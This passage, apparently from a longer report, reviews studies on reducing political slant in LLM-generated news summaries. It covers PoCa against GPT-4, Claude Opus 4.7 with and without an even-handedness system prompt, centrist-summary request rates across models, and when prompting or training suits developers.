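Lei and colleagues compared PoCa with GPT-4 on the political articles in NeuS. The average distance between a summary's polarity and that of its articles was lower for PoCa (0.1389) than for GPT-4 (0.2133). However, the whole instruction to GPT-4 was "Please summarize the following text," so the comparison does not show how PoCa would perform against a prompt that asks for neutrality or balance.

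The comparison is therefore between a trained summariser and GPT-4 given an ordinary request, and most of the difference did not come from the polarity reward. PoCa's base summariser, trained only to imitate the AllSides experts, already had an average distance of 0.1613, about 70% of the way from GPT-4's to PoCa's. On product reviews, GPT-4's distance (0.1749) was about the same as the base summariser's (0.1782), and PoCa's was 0.1533. Lei and colleagues did not try prompting GPT-4 to keep the balance of its sources, which would have been a fairer comparison.

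*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's system prompt about political even-handedness, using paired questions about opposing subjects. Anthropic adds this prompt to every conversation with the model on its website, but developers who use the model through the API do not get it automatically.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
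|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no system prompt | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after Political Consistency Training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |

With Anthropic's system prompt, Claude treated opposing subjects more alike but gave less of what users asked for, and the two changes almost cancelled out. Many fully helpful answers became only partially helpful. Training improved both measures, but for a different model, Qwen3-14B. The researchers did not train Claude with their method or give Qwen3-14B Anthropic's prompt.

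The loss of helpfulness may matter less for summaries. Most of these questions ask the model to argue one side, so a prompt that encourages caution makes the answers less useful. A summary of the minimum-wage vote doesn't need to argue a side, so the gain in consistency could still be valuable there, as long as the model isn't so cautious that it leaves out the two forecasts.

### Asking for a centrist summary

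In a study published in January 2026, Kennedy and colleagues tested how well models follow a request for a particular slant. Nine models each wrote short summaries of 1,000 articles, divided equally between left, centre and right. The prompts asked for a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning summary, or for one that was faithful to the article, and included an example of each kind of slant. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. The table shows, for six of the models, how often its label matched the request.

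| Model | Left requested | Centrist requested | Right requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 89.4% | 6.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the judge, labelled between 89.4% and 97.4% of each of the nine models' requested centrist summaries as centrist. These rates suggest that a one-line request almost solves the problem, but they may be too high, because Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models that overused the "centre" label on news articles and it also judged its own summaries.

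The other columns help to interpret the centrist figures. When Qwen 3 was asked for left-leaning summaries, the judge labelled only 11.8% of them left-leaning and probably labelled most of the rest centrist. Its 89.4% is therefore weak evidence that asking for a centrist summary had any effect. Grok 4's 92.4% is stronger evidence, because the judge readily recognised slant in Grok's summaries when the prompt asked for it. Even so, a judge that detects deliberate partisanship can miss a mild lean or an omitted argument.

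Qwen 3's resistance is also hard to reconcile with the congressional study, in which models of a similar size wrote heavily slanted summaries on request. The loaded phrases in those requests may have had a stronger effect than Kennedy and colleagues' examples. The two judges may also have used different thresholds for slant. If either explanation is right, it would be unsafe to assume that a success rate from one study applies to the other.

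### When a prompt is enough

None of these studies compares prompting with training for current frontier models on the same summaries. The studies that tried both methods on the same model used small open models, and commercial models were tested only with prompts. Advice about the strongest models therefore involves some guesswork.

For a news organisation that controls the whole request and uses a capable model, a structured prompt is the sensible place to start. It costs little to run, since Huang and colleagues' version is about 100 words long and would add roughly 3% to the text of three 1,000-word articles. Listing the arguments first makes the output somewhat longer. Editors can also read the prompt, argue about it and change it the same day, and use a different one for opinion columns.

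Self-review is harder to justify because it needs three responses for each summary and processes the source at least twice, and the gains Ri and colleagues measured were small. It may suit a few prominent stories better than a feed that condenses thousands of articles a day.

The case for training is stronger when users can write their own instructions. In the congressional study, the structured prompt remained effective against slanted requests, but someone who downloads an open model or builds a product on a commercial one can leave it out. The effects of training remain in the model's parameters, although a user with access to those parameters can retrain the model.

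Training is also more useful for a small model that follows complicated instructions poorly. The prompt that Li and colleagues tested made Gemma 2's summaries much worse, while FairPO made them fairer without that loss of quality. However, size alone is not a reliable guide, since Llama 3.1 70B complied with slanted requests almost as readily as the 8B model.

The choice also depends on how precisely the developer can measure slant. A prompt can ask for a summary that reflects the balance of its sources, but the model has no access to the classifier's scores, such as the average of 0.35 for the four minimum-wage articles. Training can teach the model to match such scores, but it can also teach it the classifier's mistakes. A prompt written once does not pick up these mistakes. If a team repeatedly rewrites the prompt to get better scores from the same classifier, the prompt will start to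 pick them up too, though much more slowly than a summariser that updates its parameters after every batch of scores.

Developers can combine prompting and training. Anthropic uses both training and a system prompt, and the congressional study could have used the structured prompt with its DPO models as well. Before paying for training, a developer could run the best available prompt on a few hundred sets of articles and have readers from both parties compare the summaries with their sources. If those readers find no consistent political lean and few missing arguments, there is little left for a classifier reward to improve. If they keep finding the same fault after several revisions of the prompt, the training should target that fault.
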